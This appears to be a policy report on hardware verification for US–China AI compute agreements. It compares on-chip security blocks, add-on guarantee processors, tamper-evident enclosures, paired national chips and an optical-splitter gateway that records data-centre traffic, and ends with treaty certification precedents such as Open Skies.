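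China could easily make the chips. SMIC and Hua Hong produce huge numbers of chips on old nodes, and Hua Hong has long experience with smart cards, which need the same kind of protected memory. American export controls on chipmaking equipment mostly concern newer nodes. The obstacle is getting American buyers to accept the chips. *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that China could build vulnerabilities into the hardware it makes. From December 2027, a 2022 US law also bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain SMIC's chips. An American government data centre would need a waiver to install a treaty chip from SMIC, even if American inspectors had supervised its entire production.

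Singapore looks like the most practical third country. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC both have large plants there, and its government has worked to stay on good terms with Washington and Beijing. Malaysia is another possibility. It has a large chip-testing industry and a foundry, SilTerra, that makes chips at nodes of 110 nanometres and above. A Chinese fund bought 40% of SilTerra in 2021. The states could have the chips made in one of these countries and tested in the other. Switzerland might be easier to agree on politically, but its chip factories are small.

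Even there, both powers would have some leverage over the foundry. It would use American equipment that needs American spare parts, and it would probably have many Chinese customers. Either power could threaten to stop production in a dispute. The states could protect themselves by having several years' supply of chips made in advance and stored under both sides' seals, although the stockpile would also preserve any flaw in the design.

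## Separate security modules compared with circuits inside the AI chip

An old foundry in Singapore could make a treaty's root of trust only if the root of trust is a separate module. A circuit inside the AI chip has to be made at the same leading-edge plant as the rest of the chip, and nobody can yet check a whole chip that advanced without destroying it. But such a circuit is hard to remove and sits next to the computation it reports on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that security features inside AI chips offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing but also pose the most severe security problems.

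### A block inside the AI chip

A Caliptra-style block is part of the AI processor's layout, so one set of masks prints both and every chip contains the block. With separate modules, a Prover might divert some AI chips before anyone attached the modules. To bypass the built-in block, the Prover would have to cut and reroute wires inside the silicon, one chip at a time, probably with a focused ion beam.

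A security block doesn't automatically have access to the AI processor's work just because they share a chip. Caliptra attests to firmware, and the chip's maker would have to add connections before the block could report on the processor's jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. A block that read these counters directly could sign the totals, and the Prover couldn't alter the signals on the way without opening the chip. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would need to be redesigned for a treaty.

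A quicker option is to use a processor already on the AI chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each Nvidia AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores, some of which make up a system processor with access to everything on the chip. New firmware could turn that processor into a guarantee processor. But only Nvidia could sign the firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that a proprietary core was running it as written.

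Auditing is the main weakness of any on-die design. Nvidia or Huawei could publish the RTL of the security block, but the Verifier would still need to know whether the rest of the chip uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy. It might match its published design and sign every report correctly while the AI processor took its instructions from somewhere else. To rule this out, inspectors would have to trace the connections between the block and the processor, which are in the part of the design the company keeps secret.

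Mistakes are also expensive, because a flaw in the silicon lasts as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari also describes a proposal to scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defences against power measurement and voltage glitches. The blocks are meant to switch off an unlicensed chip, so they would do little to help a Prover show what its chips had computed.

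### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG designers could also put the guarantee processor on the AI chip's die, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) focuses on versions that other companies could add to existing AI hardware. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a secure processor inside a securely assembled chassis. In the 2025 design, the processor and its enclosure work independently, so different parties can design and make them.

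The guarantee processor needs its own clock, a random number generator, circuits for signatures and enough memory for months of logs. Ideally it would also have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could do spot checks. The Prover's software declares each operation that the AI chip performs. The guarantee processor picks some of these operations at random, reads their inputs and outputs from the AI chip's memory, and repeats the calculations.

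If it repeats each operation with a probability of 1/192, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ false declarations is

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{191}{192}\right)^n$$

which passes 95% at 574 false declarations. A large training run has vastly more operations than that, so a Prover could hardly disguise one by lying about each step. However, the guarantee processor must be reading what is really in the memory, and that depends on where it is attached.

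### Where the module attaches

The easiest place for a separate security module is a spare expansion slot. Some of Nvidia's server trays have eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. A card in such a slot could request data directly from the AI chip's memory, which holds the model and the results of each step. This could give a very detailed view, but the request passes through several components the Prover controls, and a sophisticated Prover might send back false data. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks such reads, so Nvidia would have to change it.

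The management module is another candidate. This small board monitors a server's power use and other operating conditions, and in many newer servers it plugs in, so a data centre can replace it without replacing the motherboard. It could request the same memory reads as an expansion card, with the same weakness. Its power readings require less trust in the AI chip, because a chip can't easily hide the electricity it uses, but they reveal much less than memory reads about what the chip is computing. The one flexHEG prototype that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions relies on high-resolution power measurements.

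A network interface carries the traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. A security module in the interface sees the same data that the other servers receive, so the Prover can't show the module different data from what it sends. Replacing the interface is practical, since Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia's racks.

But a network interface misses the traffic inside a rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 AI chips through NVLink, a proprietary connection that carries 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, nine times what the network interface can handle. Taps farther from the chip are easier to build but capture less data. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap NVLink, or the memory packaged with each chip, because this would require modifying some of the most advanced parts of the hardware.

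### The interlock

An interlock is a guarantee processor on the only route by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. It can monitor and block traffic, and it can treat the chip as a black box. If the interlock is a network interface, the enclosure has to contain everything that communicates by another route, including the NVLink switches and the CPU that sends the AI chips instructions. Otherwise the Prover could bypass the interlock with an extra cable.

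The interlock also encrypts what leaves the enclosure. At the start of a job, each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the guarantee processors approved to receive the data. An unregistered AI chip that the Prover had added to the cluster couldn't read the data it received. By contrast, if the Prover's own hardware encrypts the traffic before it reaches a passive tap, the tap can't read it unless the Prover shares the keys.

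Ansari calls the performance cost of passing all traffic through a guarantee processor an open question that the published literature has not addressed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* does offer a rough estimate for the encryption. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting $B$ bytes a second would take up a share

$$\frac{75\,B}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

of an H100's capacity if the H100 did the work itself. That comes to about 0.5% for the traffic to the wider network, 3% for NVLink and 11% for the memory. In practice, dedicated circuits would do the encryption. The estimate leaves out the delay that an interlock adds to each message, which could matter more when thousands of chips are waiting for one another.

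An interlock could also count the computation behind a trained model. Each interlock keeps a table with a row for every AI chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. The row gives the number of operations that chip had done. Interlock $j$ sends its table $L_j$ ahead of any data, and the receiving interlock $i$ updates its own table by keeping the larger number in each row $c$:

$$L_i[c] \leftarrow \max\left(L_i[c],\, L_j[c]\right)$$

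Adding up the table's rows gives the total number of operations. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The table gives the correct total of 3,000 because it counts A's operations only once. For a million chips, the table would take up only about 30 megabytes.

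A Prover could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. With that wait and a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run, a Prover would need about two and a half years to reach $10^{27}$ this way. The count for each chip could come from, for example, the chip's own counters, its instructions or its power use. If the Verifier distrusts the counters, it will want to compare at least two of these sources.

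### The enclosure

A guarantee processor is of little use if the Prover can open the server and rewire it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack, and distinguishes such devices from those that respond to an attack, for example by deleting their keys.

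In a common responsive design, a fine conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or moves the conductor. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. The circuit and sensors need power even during shipping and power cuts, so the enclosure must have a battery.

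Engineers can avoid the battery by deriving a key from the enclosure itself. Small manufacturing variations make each mesh unique, so it can serve as what engineers call a physically unclonable function. When the machine starts, a circuit measures the mesh at many points and computes the key from the results. The key decrypts the secrets stored inside, including the one that signs attestations. If someone drilled through the mesh while the power was off, the measurements will differ and the secrets will stay encrypted.

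Computing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running machine. O’Gara and colleagues therefore describe a circuit that switches to continuous monitoring after start-up and erases the key if it detects an intrusion. An attacker might still read the key from the wires that carry it, unless the layout makes those wires impossible to reach without damaging the mesh.

Losing the signing key stops a chip from making credible reports, but the AI processor can still compute. Evidence of tampering is enough for verification alone, provided that inspectors come often and treat a damaged enclosure as a violation. For treaties that also need the enclosure to disable the AI chip, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers several methods:

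- A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Engineers could add one to existing hardware.
- Thousands of tiny one-way switches could scramble the chip's settings permanently, but the maker would have to design them in.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the surface of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

The enclosure could instead encrypt the firmware that the AI chip needs to run. But if one employee of the chip's maker leaked that firmware, the Prover could use it to re-enable every disabled chip.

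False alarms are costly when the response destroys the chip. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 individually enclosed chips would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. Each loss might also interrupt a training run.

Heat and repairs make the enclosure harder to design. Most research on tamper protection concerns small, cool devices such as smart cards, but a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air could flow through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or a sealed liquid loop could pass heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

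A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but something inside it will break sooner. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Assuming roughly 300 hardware faults, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have one about every 40 days at the same rate. A restart would clear some faults. For the rest, the operator would need spare chips inside the enclosure or an inspector present whenever someone opened it.

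### How the best enclosures compare with a state attacker

The American standard FIPS 140-3 defines four levels of protection for devices that hold cryptographic keys. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its secrets, and it must protect them from abnormal voltage and temperature. Accredited laboratories test whether a device meets these requirements. Passing these tests doesn't show that the device would withstand attacks by a government with custom tools, plenty of samples to destroy and several years to practise.

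Nobody has publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices that held the top rating in April 2025. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM model by exploiting its software, without breaching the enclosure. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate from public information.

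The effort needed to alter each machine determines which kinds of cheating are practical. If one team needs a week to open an enclosure, alter the hardware and hide the damage, a hundred teams would need nearly two years to alter 10,000 machines. Random inspections would probably have exposed them by then. Ansari argues that, because tampering is so hard to scale, tamper evidence is the right standard, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, and a backdoor added in the supply chain is the more serious threat from a state. This is convincing for secret training runs, but much less so for the theft of a model, which may take only one altered machine.

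### The placements side by side

The table separates modules that only observe the AI chip from modules that control its traffic, because the two kinds differ from each other almost as much as they differ from a circuit inside the chip.

| | On-die block | Separate module that observes | Separate module as interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Caliptra inside an AI processor | Expansion card or management module | Modified network interface |
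| Auditability | Public RTL for the block, but secret connections to the rest of the chip | Good, especially on an old node | Good for the security logic, harder for the high-speed circuits |
| Data access | Potentially everything on the chip | Power use, and memory if the reads are honest | All traffic crossing the enclosure, plus memory reads |
| Ways to bypass it | Edit the silicon, or design the block as a decoy | Unplug it or feed it false readings | Open the enclosure or find another route for data |
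| Retrofit | No, apart from firmware changes | Yes | Possible, but disruptive |
| AI chip maker's cooperation | Essential | Little for power, more for memory | Useful at the network interface, essential closer to the chip |
| Cost | Little extra silicon, but a flaw may mean replacing AI chips | Probably the lowest | Network hardware, enclosures, cooling and spare chips |

The flexHEG proposal suggests that the system should cost at most roughly 1–2% of the price of the hardware in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support. For a $30,000 chip, that means $300 to $600 in ordinary circumstances and $6,000 with strong political support.

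For rival states, Baker et al. and Ansari both see advantages in a dedicated processor designed purely for security. Ansari would use the AI chips' existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Baker et al. and Ansari also think the technology needs much more research before states could rely on it.

Sources disagree about how much verification should depend on a guarantee processor. Ansari worries that it is a single point of failure, and that governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Baker and colleagues would combine network taps with power sensors, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, so that a Prover would have to deceive all of them. They also think states could add external devices to AI chips already in use. If so, the spread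 of chipmaking to more countries would matter less, though each new family of AI chips might need its own adapter.

### The 2027 target

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturers begin serious work. This total consists of 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful at the frontier.

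The second period depends on how fast the world adds computing power. In early 2025, the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If every chip added after the changeover has the new hardware, the older chips' share of the total after $t$ years is

$$2.3^{-t}$$

or about 10% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the older chips would take 5.7 years to fall to 10%. Ansari cites a similar forecast of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the flexHEG estimate would put the changeover between mid-2030 and late 2034.

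The proposal's 2027 target therefore always depended on adding modules to existing hardware. According to the proposal, an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy them in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Even if all of that money went to flexHEGs, the total would be near the bottom of that cost range.

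In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG verification as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The power-measurement prototype covers only one of the guarantee processor's sources of data. Large-scale deployment in 2027 looks unrealistic because it would require going from that prototype to mass production in about a year.

Commercial security has moved faster. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, in March 2026 the cloud company Corvex put into production a system that encrypts traffic between Nvidia AI chips. A month later, Ansari still described confidential computing as limited to single chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but that most chips can't yet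 enforce rules by themselves. An open standard from the company OPAQUE is meant to lock weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

States that wanted to begin in 2027 would have to use existing tools. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne called today's attestation tools a patchwork and proposed joining them into a system that covers a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. This would in effect make the data centre one large enclosure. The Verifier would still rely on roots of trust inside proprietary chips. Aarne also noted that nobody has written the precise standards that an agreement would need to cite.

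## Using two national chips, or no shared chip at all

A jointly designed root of trust and a supervised production line both require rival states to trust the same chip. Some researchers would rather let each state rely on chips it made itself. Each bloc could put its own security chip in every machine, and the machine would release a report only if the two chips' outputs matched. Or each side could use its own processors to monitor the data centre's cables, with simple pieces of glass as the only shared parts.

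### Two chips that must match

In the version that Aarne and Petrie describe, both processors implement the same specification, and the device can lock down if their outputs differ.

Suppose an American and a Chinese chip sit side by side in a Chinese data centre. China can presumably make its own chip sign anything, but a report goes out only if both chips produce it, so China would have to corrupt a chip that the US designed and built to send a false one. The same rule protects China's secrets, because a spying function in the American chip can't send anything that the Chinese chip hasn't also produced. Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as they think the blocs won't collude.

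However, either side can halt the system by making its chip output one wrong bit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that using several manufacturers may make such sabotage more likely. Accidental errors would also halt it. If each chip made one random error a century, about 55 in every million pairs would lock up each day. Repeating the calculation before locking would clear most random errors but not deliberate ones.

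Signatures are also hard to compare. Each chip has its own private key, so neither can recompute the other's signature, and a rigged chip could hide data in the random number it uses to sign. A common form of RSA avoids this because each report has exactly one valid signature, which the other chip can check with the public key. But a large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures. ML-DSA, which is designed to resist that attack, allows many valid signatures for the same report, and an outsider can't tell whether the chip chose one to hide data.

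The two chips should share a specification but not a design. If both blocs made Earl Grey from the public RTL, a single flaw in that RTL might let an attacker make both chips produce the same false report. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya makes the same point about any system of cross-checks and calls for independently sourced hardware with little shared code. Aarne and Petrie think states could tolerate duplication if it raised the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

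### Adding a third chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that three processors could vote, so that one bad chip couldn't halt the machine. Aircraft designers use similar redundancy against accidental faults. But if one of two rivals supplies two of the chips, it wins every vote, so each rival can supply only one, and the third has to come from someone independent of both.

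Even then, majority voting makes forgery easier. Let $q$ be the chance that the Prover can secretly corrupt any given chip that it didn't make, and assume that its own chip already does what it wants. If two chips must match, the Prover succeeds with probability $q$. Under majority voting it needs only one of the other two chips, so its chance is

$$1-(1-q)^2$$

or 19% if $q$ is 10%.

| Rule | Foreign chips the Prover must corrupt | Chance of forgery if $q$ is 10% | Who can halt the system alone |
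|---|---|---|---|
| Two chips must match | The Verifier's | 10% | Either state |
| Two of three must match | The Verifier's or the third party's | 19% | Nobody |
| All three must match | The Verifier's and the third party's | 1% | Any of the three suppliers |

Voting also endangers the Prover's secrets, because the Verifier's chip and the third chip could outvote the Prover's chip and release data. The states might therefore require all three chips' outputs to match before a report goes out, but use a majority vote to decide whether to lock an AI chip. They would also need a neutral supplier for the third chip that neither state had infiltrated, and the Crypto AG affair suggests that this is hard to be sure of.

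### The comparator and the enclosure

Both sides have to trust the comparator, the circuit that checks whether the outputs match. A 256-bit comparator needs only about 500 simple gates, while the full Caliptra subsystem has 1.6 million. Engineers could make those 500 gates large enough to inspect under an ordinary microscope.

The comparator also needs protection, since a Prover that reached the comparator's wires could connect its own chip to both inputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each designed and produced by a different bloc. A Prover that knew a secret way through its own enclosure would still have to open the Verifier's without leaving a trace. Against any one state, most of the protection comes from its rival's layer, so two layers give less than twice the protection of one. Two layers would also cause more false alarms, and a technician would need both blocs'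 cooperation to repair anything inside.

If the treaty requires only reports, the Prover could own the comparator. In the Chinese data centre, the American chip would sign each report with a key that China doesn't have, and a Chinese comparator would forward the report only if it matched the Chinese chip's version. China could block a report but couldn't alter it, and the United States would notice a missing report. A jointly trusted comparator is necessary mainly when it can lock the AI chip. Either way, the American chip needs an enclosure or a guard, because China could otherwise extract its key or feed it false data.

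### A gateway that shares only glass

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply similar reasoning to a whole data centre. They propose a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway records all traffic, so a Prover can't send out the results of an undeclared job unrecorded.

The key component is the optical splitter, which copies a signal without any transistors or software. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop anyone from sending signals back up the copy. Each side connects its own processors to the copies so it can watch what the other side's devices send. Supporters call this approach the "Glass Perimeter".

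Suppose a server has computed the next token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's answer. It wraps the token in about 200 bytes of formatting and sends it as a packet, with a header that directs it to the user.

1. Before the packet arrives, devices from the two sides generate random numbers by exchanging commitments, as joint designers would for a constant. The gateway stores the numbers in a queue.
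2. A device called an active warden overwrites every part of the header that the server could choose freely, using numbers from the queue in strict order. One such part, the port number, could otherwise carry about 15 hidden bits per connection. The warden keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right place. Both sides watch its output through splitters to check that it used the right numbers.
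3. The warden holds the packet for a few milliseconds and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. The Verifier's hash processor computes a single hash from the contents of a group of packets that includes this one.
5. The hash leaves on a separate fibre. The Prover's equipment receives it and transmits it afresh, which removes anything hidden in the timing or colour of the original light. Through splitters, the Prover checks the hash against its own calculation, and the Verifier's processor checks that the Prover forwarded it unchanged.
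6. Other equipment encrypts the packet and sends it to the user. The Prover stores the contents, and the Verifier stores only the hash.

The grouping in step 4 protects the Prover. If each hash covered one token in predictable formatting, the Verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing at least ten tokens together would make this impractical.

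### Auditing the record

At any later time, the Verifier can pick stored hashes at random and challenge the Prover to explain them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. The Prover's records might show that the chosen hash covers one answer of 120 tokens and the first 30 tokens of another. Computers in a sealed facility then run the declared model on both prompts, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the stored one, the declared work accounts for that traffic.

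The odds of detection follow the same formula as for sampling chips. With 3,200 random challenges, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching a Prover that misreports one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is. Unlike dissecting a chip, a challenge also destroys nothing.

The sealed facility also uses duplicate processors. In the MIRI paper, Cankaya has the Prover, the Verifier and a third party each install their own computers in a room inside the Prover's data centre. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The Verifier's computers handle the Prover's models and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. For example, those computers can leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the Verifier can see that no verdict came out. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate. The room may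 hold as few as three racks, so it is practical to guard it very closely.

### Cost and progress

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. Storage is the largest expense they estimate for a full-scale system. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips might send out 200 million tokens a second. If each token took up 200 bytes, a year's traffic would come to 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is under 1% of the data centre's cost and consider it a pessimistic upper bound, because packing several tokens into each packet would save most of the space.

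Nobody has reported building the complete gateway. The team's Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link. Many of the parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial network taps to record trades, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch, though its users must trust whoever operates it.

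*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests on a 400-gigabit link. An ordinary server could hash packets of 1,500 bytes or more as fast as they arrived, but fell behind at 512 bytes and below, which is a problem if chatbot packets are about 200 bytes. The methods that kept up at 1,500 bytes also use a secret key. The Prover would need that key to recompute the hashes, and with the AES-based method it could then construct two different messages with the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, kept up only at 9,000 bytes. Dedicated circuits would probably solve this. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits on a $4,000 FPGA could handle about 410 gigabits a second.

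Larger trials are under way. Amodo Design is building a pilot that taps a rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs their work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

### Unnecessary or impossible?

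Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* concludes that verification needs no mutually trusted chips, only trust in physics and basic cryptography. The MIRI paper calls mutual trust in silicon "borderline impossible" between rival nations and recommends that researchers give much lower priority to mutually trusted general-purpose processors and AI chips.

The argument that a mutually trusted chip is impossible rests on doping trojans, the difficulty of proving that a chip contains nothing harmful, and three decades of attempts to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections. These are serious reasons to doubt that China will ever trust an Nvidia processor, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could trust a small security chip made on an old node. Cankaya describes doping changes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, but Sugawara's team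 detected them with one on a test chip made on an old node. The MIRI paper also exempts extremely simple custom chips from its account of why the nuclear inspection efforts failed. The survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues also cite, recommended layered defences rather than giving up on trusted chips.

The claim that shared chips are unnecessary is stronger, but the scheme requires more than "only trust in physics". Both sides have to inspect the splitters and cables, and each side's processors have to withstand attacks by the other. Cankaya also assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and of any suspicious radio signals or sounds. In effect, the scheme replaces trust in a chip with trust in a guarded building. States have far more experience of guarding buildings, but the Verifier's people and sensors would have to stay for as long as the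 treaty lasted.

### What the gateway could miss

Neither the gateway nor a shared root of trust can detect an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

The gateway makes it hard to get results out of a declared data centre, but it doesn't prevent hidden work inside. Incoming prompts are too varied for a warden to rewrite safely, so a Prover could smuggle in instructions and run a forbidden job. Restricting output may be enough to stop the theft of a large model, but it wouldn't stop a short answer from getting out. The target in the MIRI paper is to keep leaks through radio, power lines and similar routes below kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take over 250 years to leak, while a password would take less than a second.

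A much larger leak runs through the answers themselves. AI chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on the order of operations, so a re-run may not match exactly. If auditors tolerate small differences, the Prover can hide data in its choice between almost equally likely tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

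$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}$$

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the Prover controls every answer and the chips never rest. Software that makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable would close most of this channel, and DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models. The Verifier would have to insist on something similar.

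Training is harder to audit than answering prompts. A few hundred chips can serve a chatbot on their own, and their outside traffic is mostly readable text. Training may involve a whole cluster exchanging huge arrays of numbers over its internal network. Auditors would have to tap those much faster links or put the entire cluster inside one perimeter. They could also fill the machines' memory with random data and test whether the machines still hold it, which would leave little room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their storage drives.

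False alarms could also wreck the agreement, because a failed match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. If one honest re-run in a million failed and auditors did 10,000 a day at each site, each site would have a false alarm about every 100 days. Treating every failure as a violation would soon destroy the treaty, but excusing them all would let cheats pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants trials to establish what normal failures look like and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but leaves the details of that procedure open.

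The auditors also need fast AI chips for the re-runs, and those chips may come from the other side. Cankaya proposes letting a small trusted device control a fast untrusted one. The small device supplies the inputs and compares the results itself, withholding the Prover's declared result from the AI chip so that a rigged chip can't copy it. The chip might still give the same wrong answer as the Prover's chips if both contained the same trojan, so auditors should repeat some re-runs in software on their own processors.

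Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the re-runs. They would let the Prover show that a declared model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs don't depend on trust in hardware, but says the main problem is the computation they require. In one test that Cankaya cites, a proof for a fairly small model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100. At that speed, 30 such chips could produce 3,200 proofs a day, so random sampling may already be practical for small models. But the proofs don't yet reproduce AI chips' exact rounding, and the Verifier would still need the gateway's hashes to know which answers to ask about.

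### What a shared module could still do

For reports about a large, declared and well-guarded data centre, the gateway looks like a better first investment than a shared chip. Engineers can add it to existing hardware, and neither government has to accept the other's chips. If the remaining leaks prove manageable, states could have the gateway working before the designers of a joint chip agree on a threat model.

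A shared module would be more useful where the assumptions behind the gateway fail. The gateway can't disable an AI chip, so a treaty with automatic enforcement would still need a device inside the machine, and both sides would have to accept that device. A sealed module could also monitor smaller sites where permanent guards would cost too much. And it could record activity that never crosses the data centre's outer cables, including much of a training run.

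Open designs are useful even if the states never share a chip. The Verifier's hash processor sits in the Prover's building and needs a root of trust to protect its signing key, but only the Verifier has to trust it. The United States could build its own from OpenTitan in an American factory, and China could build one from a different design.

A jointly designed chip could also serve as the third chip in a system where the outputs of all three must match, so the states would not need to find a neutral supplier. Even if the joint chip contained a trojan, the Prover would still have to corrupt the Verifier's chip to forge a report, and the Verifier would still have to get past the Prover's chip to steal a secret. Each government could therefore accept the joint chip with much less certainty than it would need if it were the machine's only root of trust.

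## Joint certification of treaty equipment

Before either government installed a joint chip, the two sides would need rules for who examines it, what tests it has to pass, and what happens if one of them refuses to sign. Rivals wrote such rules for the Treaty on Open Skies, under which Russia and members of NATO flew camera aircraft over one another's territory for almost twenty years. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has certified monitoring stations in dozens of countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Britain and Norway jointly designed a device for examining a nuclear warhead without revealing its secrets.

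Engineers from different countries agreed on the equipment each time, largely because they could check its output. Checking the output of a chip that reports on secret computations is much harder.

### Certifying an Open Skies aircraft

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, gives its members the right to photograph one another's whole territory from unarmed aircraft. It had 34 members in 2019, and they made about a hundred flights a year, according to Spitzer's *Cooperative transparency* (2019). The observed state may fear that the aircraft carries a sharper camera than the rules allow, or an antenna that records its radio signals, while the observing state may fear that its host will doctor the pictures. These fears are close to those of the Prover and the Verifier, respectively.

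The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits how much detail each type of sensor may show and defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Target for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 cm | Black and white bars |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Heated target, designed after the treaty took effect |
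| Radar | 3 m | Metal corner reflectors |

According to Spitzer, a picture at 30-centimetre resolution shows a tank but not the antenna on it. The treaty also requires every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so a suspicious government can buy the same model and take it apart.

Annex D of the treaty, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the certification procedure. The aircraft's owner gives all the other members at least 60 days' notice. At least two weeks before the examination, the owner sends participants a description and photographs of each sensor and explains what every component does. Unless the members agree otherwise, up to 40 foreign experts may attend, with no more than four from any one state.

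The experts can examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner must open compartments, remove panels and supply power so that the experts can watch the sensors work. They may take measurements and keep their notes private, but may not damage or alter anything.

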